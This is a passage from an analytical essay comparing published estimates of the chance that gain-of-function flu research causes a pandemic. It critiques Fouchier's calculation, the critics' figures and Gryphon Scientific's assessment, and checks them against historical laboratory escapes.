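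There may well be more than 14 facilities, but 14 could still be too high as an input to the formula. The formula treats every facility as doing the work continuously, yet the 14 facilities produced 17 papers in nearly seven years, not much more than one each. The units are also mismatched, because the select agent programme registers whole facilities, and one facility may contain several high-containment laboratories. The 0.25% therefore covers all the select agent work at a facility, of which the flu experiments might be a small part. The formula would give a university with ten such laboratories the accident rate of all ten, even if only one worked on transmissible flu.

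A broader definition of which laboratories count can make *N* much larger. Merler and colleagues put the number of BSL-3 laboratories worldwide at several thousand, including 1,362 in the United States in 2008. If each had a 0.2% annual chance of an escape, the United States alone would have nearly three escapes a year on average. But most of these laboratories handle nothing that could cause a pandemic, so it would be wrong to combine that count with a spread probability meant for an engineered flu virus. The 2012 count has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it includes laboratories with SARS, which is easier to contain than flu.

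Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) still cite the count of 14 in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, along with the 15.8% chance of an escape and the 2.5% chance of a pandemic. They round *p* to 0.3%, which would make the chance of an escape 19%. They think the true risk is probably higher than Klotz's estimate, because the estimate covers only one class of pathogen and the number of high-containment laboratories has grown. There were 51 BSL-4 laboratories in 2023, up from the 38 that Merler and colleagues reported for 2010–11, and another 15 were planned. New BSL-4 laboratories are only indirect evidence about *N*, since they may be for work on Ebola or other viruses that spread much less easily than flu.

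### From a pandemic to human extinction

In the subtitle of a 2019 paper, Klotz asks whether this research is an existential risk to humanity, but the calculations go no further than pandemic deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had already gone further in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). In one of their three models, they start with a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in this type of research in the United States causes a global pandemic, a figure taken from a study that the US government commissioned from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. They double this to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon judged about as serious as accidents, and then multiply by four because they assume that a quarter of the research happens in the United States.

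This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. Klotz's 2019 figures imply about 0.5% a year for accidents alone, so the two calculations are compatible up to this point. Millett and Snyder-Beattie next assume that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to human extinction or something comparable, such as a permanent collapse of civilization. This puts the annual risk of such an outcome between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million.

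They call the one in 10,000 chance that a pandemic leads to extinction "somewhat arbitrary", though they also consider it excessively conservative. Their comparison of ways to spend money on biosecurity depends heavily on it. They estimated that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce the extinction risk by 1% over a century. Because extinction would also prevent all future lives, they put the loss at 10^16 life-years (10,000 trillion). In this model, saving a life-year by reducing extinction risk costs between $31 and $1,600, while preventing a biological attack that kills tens of thousands of people costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year. But if only one pandemic in 100 million led to extinction, reducing extinction risk would cost $310,000 to $16 million per life-year and would lose its cost advantage.

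The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes this step in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), concluding that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for their extinction estimates. He points out that the thousand-page government study doesn't mention existential risk, and that the largest death toll it models is 80 million. That is about 1% of the world's population, and nothing in the study shows how the toll could rise to include everyone.

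Thorstad also doubts that anyone believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. He was criticizing the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of such a catastrophe from natural pandemics by 2100 at one in 10,000, but the point also applies to the assumption about laboratory pandemics. One reader replied that the proper comparison is with 10,000 different pandemics, some far deadlier than COVID-19. This is a good reply, especially for engineered viruses whose death rate in people is unknown. It shows that the probability could be higher than COVID-19 suggests, but not how to estimate it.

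Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that uncertainty about a seemingly tiny risk shouldn't reassure us, because the true risk could be much larger than the estimate. They are right that ignorance doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, but it also gives no reason to choose one in 10,000 over one in 100 million. The escape rate and the spread probability are based on accident records and epidemic models. The one in 10,000 figure is based on neither, so the extinction estimate is mostly a guess.

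## Why did a virologist's figure come out millions of times lower?

For most of 2014, only the critics had published numerical risk estimates. CIDRAP's *Experts call for alternatives to 'gain-of-function' flu studies* reported that Fouchier and another leading defender of the experiments said Lipsitch and Galvani had overestimated the risk. The critics complained in a June commentary, CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014), that no defender they knew of had offered any estimate beyond the word "safe".

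In December 2014, Fouchier wrote in *Gain-of-function experiments* (Duprex, Fouchier and colleagues, 2014), a set of answers from five scientists with differing views, that neither the risks nor the benefits were "truly quantifiable". When Lipsitch presented the estimates at a symposium that month, Fouchier responded, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Yet in January 2015 he published his own calculation, which implied that his Rotterdam laboratory would cause a spreading infection at most once in 33 billion years. The critics had estimated that one laboratory would cause a pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 years.

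### Fouchier's calculation

Fouchier started from the same accident reports as the critics and, like them, multiplied the chance of an infection by the chance that it spreads. But he objected that an average over hundreds of laboratories ignores the precautions any one of them takes. In an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory, people handle viruses in open-fronted cabinets that draw air inward. At Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam, staff did all the transmission work in airtight boxes kept at lower pressure than the room, reaching in through fitted gloves. Only experienced people could enter, they worked in pairs when handling animals, and all of them had received an H5N1 vaccine. Anyone who might have been exposed would immediately take oseltamivir, an antiviral drug, and go into quarantine.

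Fouchier gave these measures numbers and multiplied them together.

| Step | Multiply by | Result | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, per person-year | | under 1.4 in 100,000 | no viral infections in 70,000 person-years |
| Sealed boxes, protective gear, training, working in pairs | 0.1 | under 1.4 in a million | assumption |
| Vaccination | 0.35 | under 5 in 10 million | flu vaccines are about 65% effective |
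| Antiviral drug after exposure | 0.2 | under 1 in 10 million | the drug is about 80% effective |
| Spread, once someone is infected | | 5% to 60% | the critics' range |
| Vaccinated, treated workers shed less virus | 0.01 | 0.05% to 0.6% | assumption, citing human and ferret studies |
| Quarantine | 0.01 | 0.0005% to 0.006% | one contact at most, instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 0.5 | 0.00025% to 0.003% | assumption |
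| Infection that spreads, per person-year | | 0.25 to 3 in a trillion | product of the two parts |
| Infection that spreads, per laboratory-year | 10 | 2.5 to 30 in a trillion | ten people have access |

A yearly chance of thirty in a trillion works out to once in 33 billion years. Fouchier called the risk negligible, noting that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

The critics put the risk of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.12% per laboratory-year before rounding. Both ends of that range are 40 million times higher than Fouchier's, because the critics' infection rate is 2,000 times higher and their probability of spread is 20,000 times higher. Fouchier gave no death toll, though he thought theirs unrealistic. Even with their worst case of 1.6 billion deaths, his probabilities would give at most 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year, compared with the critics' 2,000 to 1.6 million.

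Most of this gap comes from the six reductions in the table, which together lower the estimate by a factor of nearly 3 million. Fouchier's reading of the accident record lowers the infection rate by a factor of only about 14.

### What zero infections can prove

None of the 11 infections in the US reports involved a virus, so Fouchier put the rate for viruses below one in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.05%. He then calculated the risk per person-year instead. The select agent laboratories had an average of 34 people with access, compared with ten at his laboratory in Rotterdam, so this lowered the estimate for his laboratory by a further factor of 3.4.

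Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not show that the rate is below one in 2,044. If that were exactly the true rate, there would still be a 37% chance of no infections over that period. They applied the rule of three, a standard statistical result. When an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the rule puts the 95% upper limit on its probability per trial at about 3/*n*.

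The rule follows from the formula for no escapes, because (1 − *p*)^*n* falls to 5% when *p* × *n* is about 3. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one infection would have been more than 95%. For 2,044 laboratory-years, the limit is about 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% that Fouchier was trying to improve on.

Even 0.15% is too low, because Fouchier removed the bacterial infections from the count but left laboratories that worked only with bacteria in the 2,044 laboratory-years. If a third of the laboratory-years involved viruses, the limit would be 0.44%, more than twice the critics' rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby also knew of no evidence that bacteriologists have more accidents than virologists at the same containment level, and they pointed to viral infections at high-containment laboratories in other countries.

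They were right about the statistics, but the error has little effect on the result. Replacing one in 2,044 with three in 2,044 only triples Fouchier's estimated rate, to about once in 11 billion years.

The rule of three is more damaging to another of his arguments. Fouchier noted that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. He later said that just over a handful of laboratories had done this work with bird flu. If six laboratories each worked for ten years, zero infections in those 60 laboratory-years would be compatible with a rate as high as 5% a year. A laboratory like his would need 3 million years without an infection to confirm a rate of one in a million from an accident record alone.

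Direct evidence about flu was just as limited. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005*, a 2006 article, found no infections among laboratory staff who may have been exposed to a flu strain. But it covered only a few people and concluded that the risk of catching flu in a laboratory was unknown.

### The assumed reductions

Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how effective individual safety measures were. He assumed that his laboratory's containment, equipment, training and staffing rules made infections at least ten times less likely. An airtight box might reduce infections from splashes and airborne droplets inside the laboratory by much more than that, but it can't prevent infections that start somewhere else. If 10% of infections started in ways these measures don't address, even perfect measures would only reduce the total tenfold.

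The reduction for vaccination had better support, and for H5N1 it may have been too small. The 65% came from studies of the general population, whereas Fouchier's staff had antibody levels averaging 987, on a scale where 40 usually counts as protective against seasonal flu. But some ferret experiments used flu subtypes that had no licensed vaccine at the time. Fouchier's group also had to make its transmissible H5N1 strain before it could test whether vaccine antibodies and antiviral drugs still worked against it. Someone deciding whether to approve such an experiment wouldn't yet have those results.

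The virologist's figure also double-counts the protection from vaccines and prompt treatment, as Lipsitch and Inglesby objected, because many workers in the US accident data already had access to both. How much this matters depends on how many workers were vaccinated against the microbes they handled, and neither side gave that number.

The assumed hundredfold reduction in shedding had much weaker support. Fouchier assumed that a vaccinated and treated worker would give off a hundredth as much virus, and that the chance of an outbreak would fall by the same proportion. Lipsitch and Inglesby looked instead at how often treated patients infect other people, citing household trials in which oseltamivir made patients about five times less infectious. For vaccination, a review of published studies had found no clear effect, with a best guess of a 40% reduction. Together, these estimates imply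 that a worker would be five to eight times less infectious. Replacing the hundredfold reduction with this range would by itself raise Fouchier's result by a factor of 12 to 20.

To estimate the effect of quarantine, Fouchier compared the roughly 100 people an adult normally meets in five days with the one person, a partner, whom a quarantined worker might still see. This gives a 99% reduction only if a partner and a stranger on a train are equally likely to catch the virus. In the Dutch simulation by Merler and colleagues, about 30% of transmission happened at home. A quarantine that allows contact with a partner therefore removes much less than 99% of the danger, unless the partner is also in quarantine.

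### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the reductions is valid only if each safeguard works just as well when the others have failed. That is a poor assumption here, because quarantine and antiviral treatment both begin only when somebody notices an exposure. Much of the reduction in shedding also requires somebody to notice, since it comes partly from the drug. An unnoticed exposure therefore defeats several safeguards at once, which makes it a common cause of failure.

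Fouchier's factors for the drug, shedding and quarantine are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.01, which multiply to one in 50,000. Suppose instead that one exposure in five goes unnoticed, and that all three safeguards do nothing in those cases. The combined factor is then about 0.2, even if the safeguards work perfectly the rest of the time, and Fouchier's final probability becomes 10,000 times higher. A fourth safeguard that also depended on noticing the exposure would hardly help.

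At a 2014 workshop, the biosafety specialist Barbara Johnson said that people recognize the causes of only about 20% of laboratory-acquired infections, according to the National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015). Even that figure may be too high. Often there is no needle stick, bite or dropped pipette to alert anyone. At the same workshop, Robbin Weyant of the CDC reported 3,780 potential exposures to select agents between 2005 and 2012, but only ten infections. Exposures that people notice seem to lead to illness very rarely, which is encouraging about the response to them but is little evidence of what happens after exposures that nobody notices.

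Fouchier argued that electronic monitoring and visual checks made an unnoticed exposure unlikely in Rotterdam. He may well have been right about leaks and pressure failures. The 20% figure is for laboratories in general, many of which lack sealed boxes and alarms. But monitoring the equipment wouldn't reveal that someone had mistakenly sent live virus to another building.

Something like that happened in all three of the CDC accidents that made the news in 2014. Staff sent out anthrax and Ebola samples that they wrongly believed were no longer infectious, and a flu sample that they didn't know contained H5N1. The recipients had no reason to take special precautions. In such a case, the first laboratory's boxes, training, vaccinations, drugs and quarantine rules all fail together, because the infection happens somewhere else. Theft would bypass them too.

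Fouchier replied that he couldn't see how these incidents affected his calculation, since none led to an infection. The incidents don't provide an infection rate, but they do show that dangerous material can bypass every safeguard he counted, a route to which his calculation assigns a probability of zero.

### If the viruses are harmless to people

The last reduction in the table halves the estimate because the viruses had adapted to ferrets. Fouchier thought this was extremely conservative. Virologists have often made viruses less harmful to people by growing them in other animals or in cells, as they did with the viruses in the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. His strains also spread less efficiently between ferrets than pandemic and seasonal flu do.

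If the strains really were half as transmissible, the risk could fall by far more than the factor of two Fouchier applied. Halving an R0 of 1.5 gives 0.75, which is below the threshold of 1, so the outbreak would die out. Transmissibility is therefore the only reduction for which his method may seriously understate his case.

But it wasn't clear that the strains were harmless. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that all six ferrets given the virus through the windpipe died, whether they received the wild strain or the transmissible one. None of the six that caught the transmissible strain through the air died, but so small a sample is consistent with a death rate of up to 46%. An H7N1 bird flu virus had become transmissible in ferrets without becoming less deadly. Fouchier's description of his virus had also become milder over time. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the government's advisory board,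 complained in 2012 that his new account did not match the original paper.

In *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015) used 240 estimates of how often flu passes between ferrets or between people to test how well spread in ferrets predicts spread in people. Airborne spread between ferrets explained 66% of the variation in how well flu subtypes spread between people. The three most transmissible H5N1 strains from the disputed experiments all fell in the range typical of viruses that spread widely among people.

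This is a reason to take the danger seriously, but the evidence about any single strain is weak. No experiment in the review used more than 12 ferrets, and identifying a dangerous strain reliably could take more than 30. For all three H5N1 strains, the uncertainty range included values at which the test is inconclusive or points to a virus that wouldn't spread. The link between spread in ferrets and spread in people may also be weaker for strains that researchers selected for spreading between ferrets, since selection could favour changes that help only in ferrets.

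Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the argument about ferret adaptation undercut the defenders' own case for the experiments. The main public health case was that mutations found in ferrets help officials recognize dangerous wild viruses. If those mutations often make a virus harmless to people, they are a poor warning sign. If only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to people, the pandemic risk would fall to a quarter of the critics' estimate, which is still high, but officials who relied on the mutations would target the wrong virus at least three times out of four.

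The two claims are in tension, but Lipsitch and Inglesby went too far in suggesting that this could cancel or even reverse the benefit. A warning sign that is right a quarter of the time can be very useful if only one wild strain in 100 is dangerous. The more serious problem is that nobody knew how often the sign was right. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, and when Fouchier's own group added that mutation, it made no detectable difference.

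### The case for judging a single laboratory

Fouchier was right that an average can be unfair to a careful laboratory, just as an average over every aircraft in use would be a poor measure of a new airliner's safety. Regulators also approve particular experiments in particular buildings, so they need to know what the safeguards there achieve. They couldn't learn this from the accident data, which didn't separate laboratories with sealed boxes from those without.

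In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (Fouchier, 2015), published that April, he conceded to Lipsitch and Inglesby that the factor of ten for containment was an assumption that needed more analysis. He also agreed that vaccines were not readily available for some subtypes, though he thought this increased the risk only modestly. Finally, he accepted that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus, but said his laboratory had separate security measures that he couldn't describe in detail.

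Klotz had applied Fouchier's infection rate to 30 laboratories over ten years. Fouchier objected that far fewer laboratories did this work and that all of them had rigorous safety practices. He also complained that Klotz used a 10% spread probability without explaining why Fouchier's safeguards should be ignored. This was fair, because the critics' spread probability made no allowance for a worker who is vaccinated, treated and isolated.

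A rough compromise is to apply Fouchier's reductions for containment, vaccination and ferret adaptation to the critics' range. If treatment and quarantine also prevent spread whenever someone notices the exposure, but one exposure in five goes unnoticed, the chance of a pandemic is between about one in 3 million and one in 300,000 per laboratory-year. That is nearly 300 times lower than the critics' estimate, but still more than 100,000 times higher than Fouchier's. Expected deaths would be between 7 and 5,600 per laboratory-year.

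These inputs are also guesses, and they favor Fouchier's position. Better data would have helped both sides. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish infections and laboratory-years by biosafety level, and wanted individual laboratories to report their incidents openly. Fouchier hoped the government's planned risk assessment would measure what each safeguard contributes.

### Other virologists' objections

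Fouchier also argued in *Gain-of-function experiments* that the critics had treated every laboratory incident as if it could spread infection to other people. But the 0.2% rate includes only confirmed infections, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

Another contributor, the virologist Paul Duprex, described working in a BSL-4 laboratory with backups for air, power and escape in a fire. He argued that virologists have every reason to be careful because they would be the first to get sick. That self-interest protects the public less than it protects workers, because a worker can recover from a mild infection after passing it on. Duprex opposed the funding pause, but wrote that completely resisting proper risk-benefit analysis was not the answer either.

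Imperiale and the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall took a position between the camps. Both had signed the Cambridge Working Group's statement, but in *Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Experiments with Pathogens of Pandemic Potential* (2014), they argued that nobody could defend the claim that the risk was overwhelming compared with the benefit, because the experiments had already produced valuable knowledge and their full benefit might not be clear for years. They were just as critical of the claim that the risk was minimal, which they said "defies hard evidence of human fallibility".

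They still wanted people to do the calculations. They pointed out that hospital and university committees routinely make decisions about risk with incomplete data, and that working through the numbers can reveal ways to make an experiment safer. This is a better response to uncertain inputs than Fouchier's preference for no numbers. His own calculation was useful because it made his assumptions explicit enough for others to challenge.

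Four years later, Imperiale and Casadevall were less hopeful that calculation would settle anything. Their 2018 paper, *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, attributed the gap between the critics' estimates and Fouchier's near-zero one to assumptions. They proposed starting with the importance of the scientific question and accepting more risk for a more important one. That may help people decide how much risk is acceptable, but they would still need to estimate the risk to know whether it falls within that limit.

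Later defences put more weight on what the technique had taught scientists. *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* (Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale, 2023) credited gain-of-function experiments with helping to show that DNA carries genes and with making synthetic insulin possible. Few critics would have disagreed, but the value of insulin doesn't show whether experiments with potential pandemic pathogens were worth the risk.

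### The chance that the model is wrong

Lipsitch and Inglesby ended their reply with an argument from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg about estimating very unlikely catastrophes. When a calculation gives an extremely small probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be much larger. The true risk then depends mostly on how likely the catastrophe is if the calculation is wrong.

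If *q* is the chance that the model is wrong, the total probability has two parts:

Total probability = (1 − *q*) × (probability if the model is right) + *q* × (probability if the model is wrong)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's model is wrong, and that in that case the true risk is one in 10,000 per laboratory-year, the low end of the critics' range. That possibility contributes 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million, to the total risk. The model's own estimate adds at most 30 in a trillion, so the total is still about one in a million, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's highest figure. The total would be about the same if the model's estimate were another thousand times smaller.

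One would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that the model was right to bring the second part down to 30 in a trillion. Nobody could be that sure of a calculation that assumes several of its factors and makes no allowance for samples that leave the building. People get even simple arithmetic wrong more often than one time in a million, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's own article was published with the wrong death toll.

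Model error affects the critics' estimate much less than it affects a probability of 30 in a trillion, which can't be relied on if there is much doubt about the model behind it. If there were a 50% chance that the critics' model was wrong and the true risk was zero, an estimate of one in 1,000 would only fall to one in 2,000.

Both the 1% and the one in 10,000 are judgments, so the argument doesn't show that the true risk is one in a million. Used carelessly, it could make any harmless activity look dangerous, because any reassuring calculation might be mistaken. It needs an independent reason to think that the risk would be substantial if the model were wrong. The accident record provides one here, because workers in high-containment laboratories get infected, and a flu virus that spreads easily could start a pandemic from one infection.

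## How well have the estimates held up against later evidence?

The government risk assessment that both sides had asked for appeared in draft in December 2015. The National Institutes of Health paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for it, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The assessment didn't settle whose estimate was more accurate, because Gryphon decided that the data needed to estimate absolute risk reliably did not exist, and gave most of its results as comparisons.

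### What Gryphon measured

The critics and Fouchier had both started from recorded infections, whereas Gryphon tried to build the infection rate from its parts, using fault trees. A fault tree starts from a bad outcome, such as an infected worker, and traces back the combinations of failures that could produce it, with a probability for each. Interviews with laboratory staff filled gaps in the literature, such as how often people do ferret experiments and how many animals they infect (Casagrande 2016, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, a presentation by the study's leader). Where a failure probability varied with the circumstances, the model drew it at random from a range centred on the typical case (Gryphon Scientific, *Detailed Descriptions of the Fault Tree Analyses*). Other models then estimated whether an infection would cause a local outbreak, whether the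 outbreak would escape control, and how many people a pandemic would kill.

The estimates were weakest in their data on human error. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) report in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that they found only one set of error measurements from biological workplaces, which covered animal bites. They borrowed the other rates from similar tasks in other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. This mattered a great deal because human error dominated the risk in their model. For example, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the airflow alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail.

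Uncertainty about human error affects a comparison of two viruses much less than it affects an estimate of either one's absolute risk. If workers make mistakes at five times the modeled rate, the risks from a natural strain and a modified one both rise about fivefold, so the ratio between them hardly changes. Casagrande gave the example of a recent seasonal flu strain altered so that existing immunity no longer recognizes it. An outbreak would be two to three times as likely to escape local control and might kill ten times as many people, so the risk would be 20 to 30 times as high.

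By this method, making bird flu transmissible between people greatly increased the risk, since wild strains barely spread that way. Most modified strains were still less dangerous than the worst natural pandemic strain. The main exception was a flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected, which is close to what critics of the ferret experiments feared.

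The comparisons depended on the baseline, though. In January 2016, Gryphon rated the 1918 virus as the most dangerous natural strain. By February it had switched to the 1957 virus, after allowing for the immunity people had gained in 2009 from a pandemic virus related to the 1918 one. The 1957 virus was only a tenth as deadly as the 1918 virus but would now cause more than 100 times as many cases. A ratio also doesn't show whether the baseline risk is acceptable. A modified virus that is 20 times as dangerous as a nearly harmless strain may still be less dangerous than a different, unmodified virus.

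### The absolute figures

The government had asked for an absolute estimate, so the report briefly gave one. Undark gives the final version as one infection every three to 8.5 years across US influenza and coronavirus laboratories, with about a one in 250 chance that an infection leads to a pandemic. Together, these imply a pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years. Casagrande told Undark that the report had explained why such an estimate was "a bad idea".

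The infection rate behind Gryphon Scientific's draft estimate was largely a guess. According to the draft, as quoted in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015), Gryphon knew of no infections at about 100 laboratories over 20 years. It assumed that three had gone unreported, and concluded that these laboratories together would cause a pandemic every 750 to 5,000 years.

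Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.15%, not far below the critics' 0.2%, so nearly all of the disagreement is about spread. Gryphon estimated a one in 250 (0.4%) chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic, by multiplying a 2% chance of a local outbreak by a 20% chance that the outbreak becomes a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby used 5% to 60%. Part of the reason for the difference is that Gryphon's figure is for seasonal flu, to which many people have some immunity.

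Klotz thought the first of these steps was unnecessary, because one infected researcher can start a pandemic directly, and that removing it would raise the probability 50-fold. He wasn't quite right, since a pandemic has to begin with local spread somewhere, but 2% is very low for a virus as contagious as flu. The figure is probably so low because laboratory workers have health checks and isolation rules. Gryphon's analysts found that, without these protections, a secretly infected member of the public was much more likely to start an outbreak. One such infection every 50 to 200 years would match the risk from an accidental infection every three to 8.5 years, which makes a covert infection roughly 20 times as dangerous as a worker's. If workers were no more likely than anyone else to isolate, Gryphon's 0.4% would become about 8%, which is within the critics' range. Gryphon's reassuring figure,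 like Fouchier's, therefore depends heavily on somebody noticing the infection.

Klotz also calculated what Gryphon's numbers would imply for transmissible bird flu. Gryphon thought an infection was only 0.03 times as likely in a SARS laboratory as in a seasonal flu laboratory, mostly because of better containment. Klotz assumed similar precautions for bird flu, kept the 0.4%, and supposed that a pandemic would infect a quarter of humanity and kill 5% of those infected. This gave about 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year. That is less than a hundredth of the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but Klotz pointed out that it is still far more than an ethics committee would accept in a study of human volunteers.

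*Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) attributes to human error 594 of the 749 incidents reported to the select agent programme between 2009 and 2015, and 86 of the 128 reported to the National Institutes of Health. Klotz argued that these reports were enough to quantify human error. They do show that better equipment alone won't prevent most incidents, but they don't include the error rates that Gryphon lacked. A fault tree requires rates such as the number of spills per thousand times somebody carries a dish, and nobody counts how often people carry dishes without spilling them. An analyst who starts from infections per laboratory-year doesn't need those rates, so Klotz could reasonably calculate a risk from the same records that Gryphon found inadequate.

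### Two estimates for one laboratory

Estimates for the planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas show how much a calculation built from several parts can change. Klotz and Sylvester's worst case of 2.4% a year, or about 70% over 50 years, came from the first official assessment, in 2010. A 2012 revision put the chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and infect livestock at 0.11% over the same 50 years, or about one in 45,000 a year. The annual estimate fell by a factor of about 1,100 before the laboratory opened.

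A better design could explain some of the fall, but a National Research Council committee that reviewed the revision found the new figure unsupported. The committee objected to the optimistic rates of human error and to how the analysts handled dependencies between failures. Such dependencies can change a result more than a thousandfold, as they would in Fouchier's calculation if some exposures went unnoticed. Ritterson and Casagrande note that the revision used the same failure rate for every type of mistake in every incident.

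The 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth virus from Pirbright, England, is a useful check on the revised Kansas estimate. Pirbright was the only site in the country with permission to hold the virus. A damaged pipe leaked partly treated waste into the ground, and construction vehicles probably carried contaminated mud to nearby farms. The outbreak infected 278 animals. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues report in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* that the pipe damage was known but had not been repaired. At the revised Kansas rate of one escape in 45,000 per year, 20 such sites operating for 50 years each would have had about a 2% chance of any escape. Pirbright also had a vaccine factory that grew the virus in bulk, so the comparison is imperfect, but the escape makes one in 45,000 hard to believe without strong evidence that Kansas would be far safer.

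### What the incident records contain

Several researchers have compiled lists of accidents from around the world. Williams, Lewis and colleagues, in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, cite a rate of 1.73 accidental or deliberate exposures to dangerous pathogens a year, based on a list that David Manheim and Gregory Lewis compiled for 1975 to 2016. That rate implies about 70 events in all. Yet the US select agent programme alone recorded 11 infections in seven years, or nearly 1.6 a year, and received more than 100 incident reports annually. The two counts use different criteria, but the worldwide rate is barely higher than the rate for one class of laboratory in one country, so the worldwide list must be missing a great many events.

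Some kinds of accident are more likely than others to go unrecorded. As Williams and colleagues explain, an accident that infects nobody may pass unnoticed, while the people responsible for a large outbreak have strong reasons to hide it. The records therefore over-represent accidents of middling severity, accidents in more open countries, and accidents involving pathogens that a worker could hardly have caught anywhere else. Seasonal flu caught in a laboratory, for example, is hard to distinguish from flu caught elsewhere. In 2022, Dutch officials found a wild poliovirus in sewage and traced it to a laboratory worker who had no symptoms. Without the sewage testing, this infection would probably not be in any database.

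Many countries don't require laboratories to report infections, according to Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023). Even reported infections often lack a confirmed cause. Of 11 relevant infections that Klotz examined in the NIH records, facilities had confirmed a cause for only three.

Dhawan and colleagues counted 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 caused cases in the community and 29 caused deaths. More than 700,000 of the 702,267 deaths they counted came from the 1977 influenza, so the total is a poor guide to the other leaks. The list also mixes different kinds of event. In one of the largest, a company sold polio vaccine containing live virus in 1955, which is very different from an infected researcher carrying a virus out of the laboratory.

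The SARS escapes are closer to what the critics had in mind. Dhawan and colleagues count six infections in 2003 and 2004, one each in Singapore and Taiwan and four at an institute in Beijing. Five of the six people infected nobody else. The sixth, a graduate student in Beijing, travelled home by train while ill. The student's mother caught the virus and died. A nurse also caught it and passed it to five more people before quarantine ended the outbreak.

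At least two of the six weren't working with SARS. The student in Singapore was handling West Nile virus contaminated with SARS, and the student in Beijing belonged to a department that studied diarrhoea viruses. Precautions for people who knowingly handle a dangerous virus would have done little to protect either of them. This supports the critics' complaint that Fouchier's calculation left out infections like these.

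The escapes are weaker evidence about the spread probability. Six infections without a pandemic are compatible, at the 95% level, with any probability up to about 39%. SARS is easier to contain than flu, because people with SARS usually become infectious only after they feel ill. Nobody knows how many laboratories held the virus at the time, so the six infections don't give a rate per laboratory-year.

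### The 1977 influenza

In May 1977, an H1N1 flu virus appeared in northeast China and soon spread through the Soviet Union and around the world. H1N1 had been absent from people for about 20 years. The new virus was genetically very close to strains from 1949 and 1950, as if it had been frozen since then. It mostly affected people under 21, who had never been exposed to related viruses. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that there had been a laboratory accident.

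Researchers now generally agree that the virus came from some human activity but still disagree about which. Many samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that scientists selected for when making live flu vaccines. Dhawan and colleagues attribute the outbreak to an accidental release during laboratory work, perhaps on a vaccine strain that was not yet weak enough. Williams and colleagues consider the question open, with a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial as the leading explanations.

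The laboratory-year formula doesn't describe a vaccine trial, in which researchers deliberately give a virus to many volunteers. The risk in a trial depends on the number of volunteers and how well the researchers weakened the virus. The 1977 virus was also an old natural strain, not one that researchers had made more transmissible.

Even if the pandemic was a laboratory accident, it would be weak evidence of how often research starts pandemics, because one in 50 years is compatible with a true average anywhere from one every nine years to one every 2,000 years. It would still be strong evidence that research of some kind can start a pandemic, which Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years made sound almost impossible. The smallest death toll that Lipsitch and Inglesby considered was nearly 30 times its actual toll.

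### How many pandemics should there have been?

The higher of the two estimates, a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per full-time worker-year, looks implausibly high. About 10,000 people a year had permission to handle select agents in the United States. If they had all been doing this work full time, by this estimate they would have started between five and 60 pandemics a year.

The estimate applies only to work on dangerous, transmissible flu, which very few people do. How badly it conflicts with history depends on how many people do this work, and no one has counted them. The table uses Klotz's figure of 14 facilities for the first two rows and assumes that no pandemic in the decade came from this research.

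| Full-time workers | Pandemics expected in ten years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (one per facility) | 0.07 to 0.84 | 93% to 43% |
| 70 (five per facility) | 0.35 to 4.2 | 70% to 1.5% |
| 200 | 1 to 12 | 37% to 0.0006% |

The top of the range looks too high unless the workforce was very small, which it may have been, given how few papers the 14 facilities published. The bottom of the range is consistent with the evidence in every row of the table.

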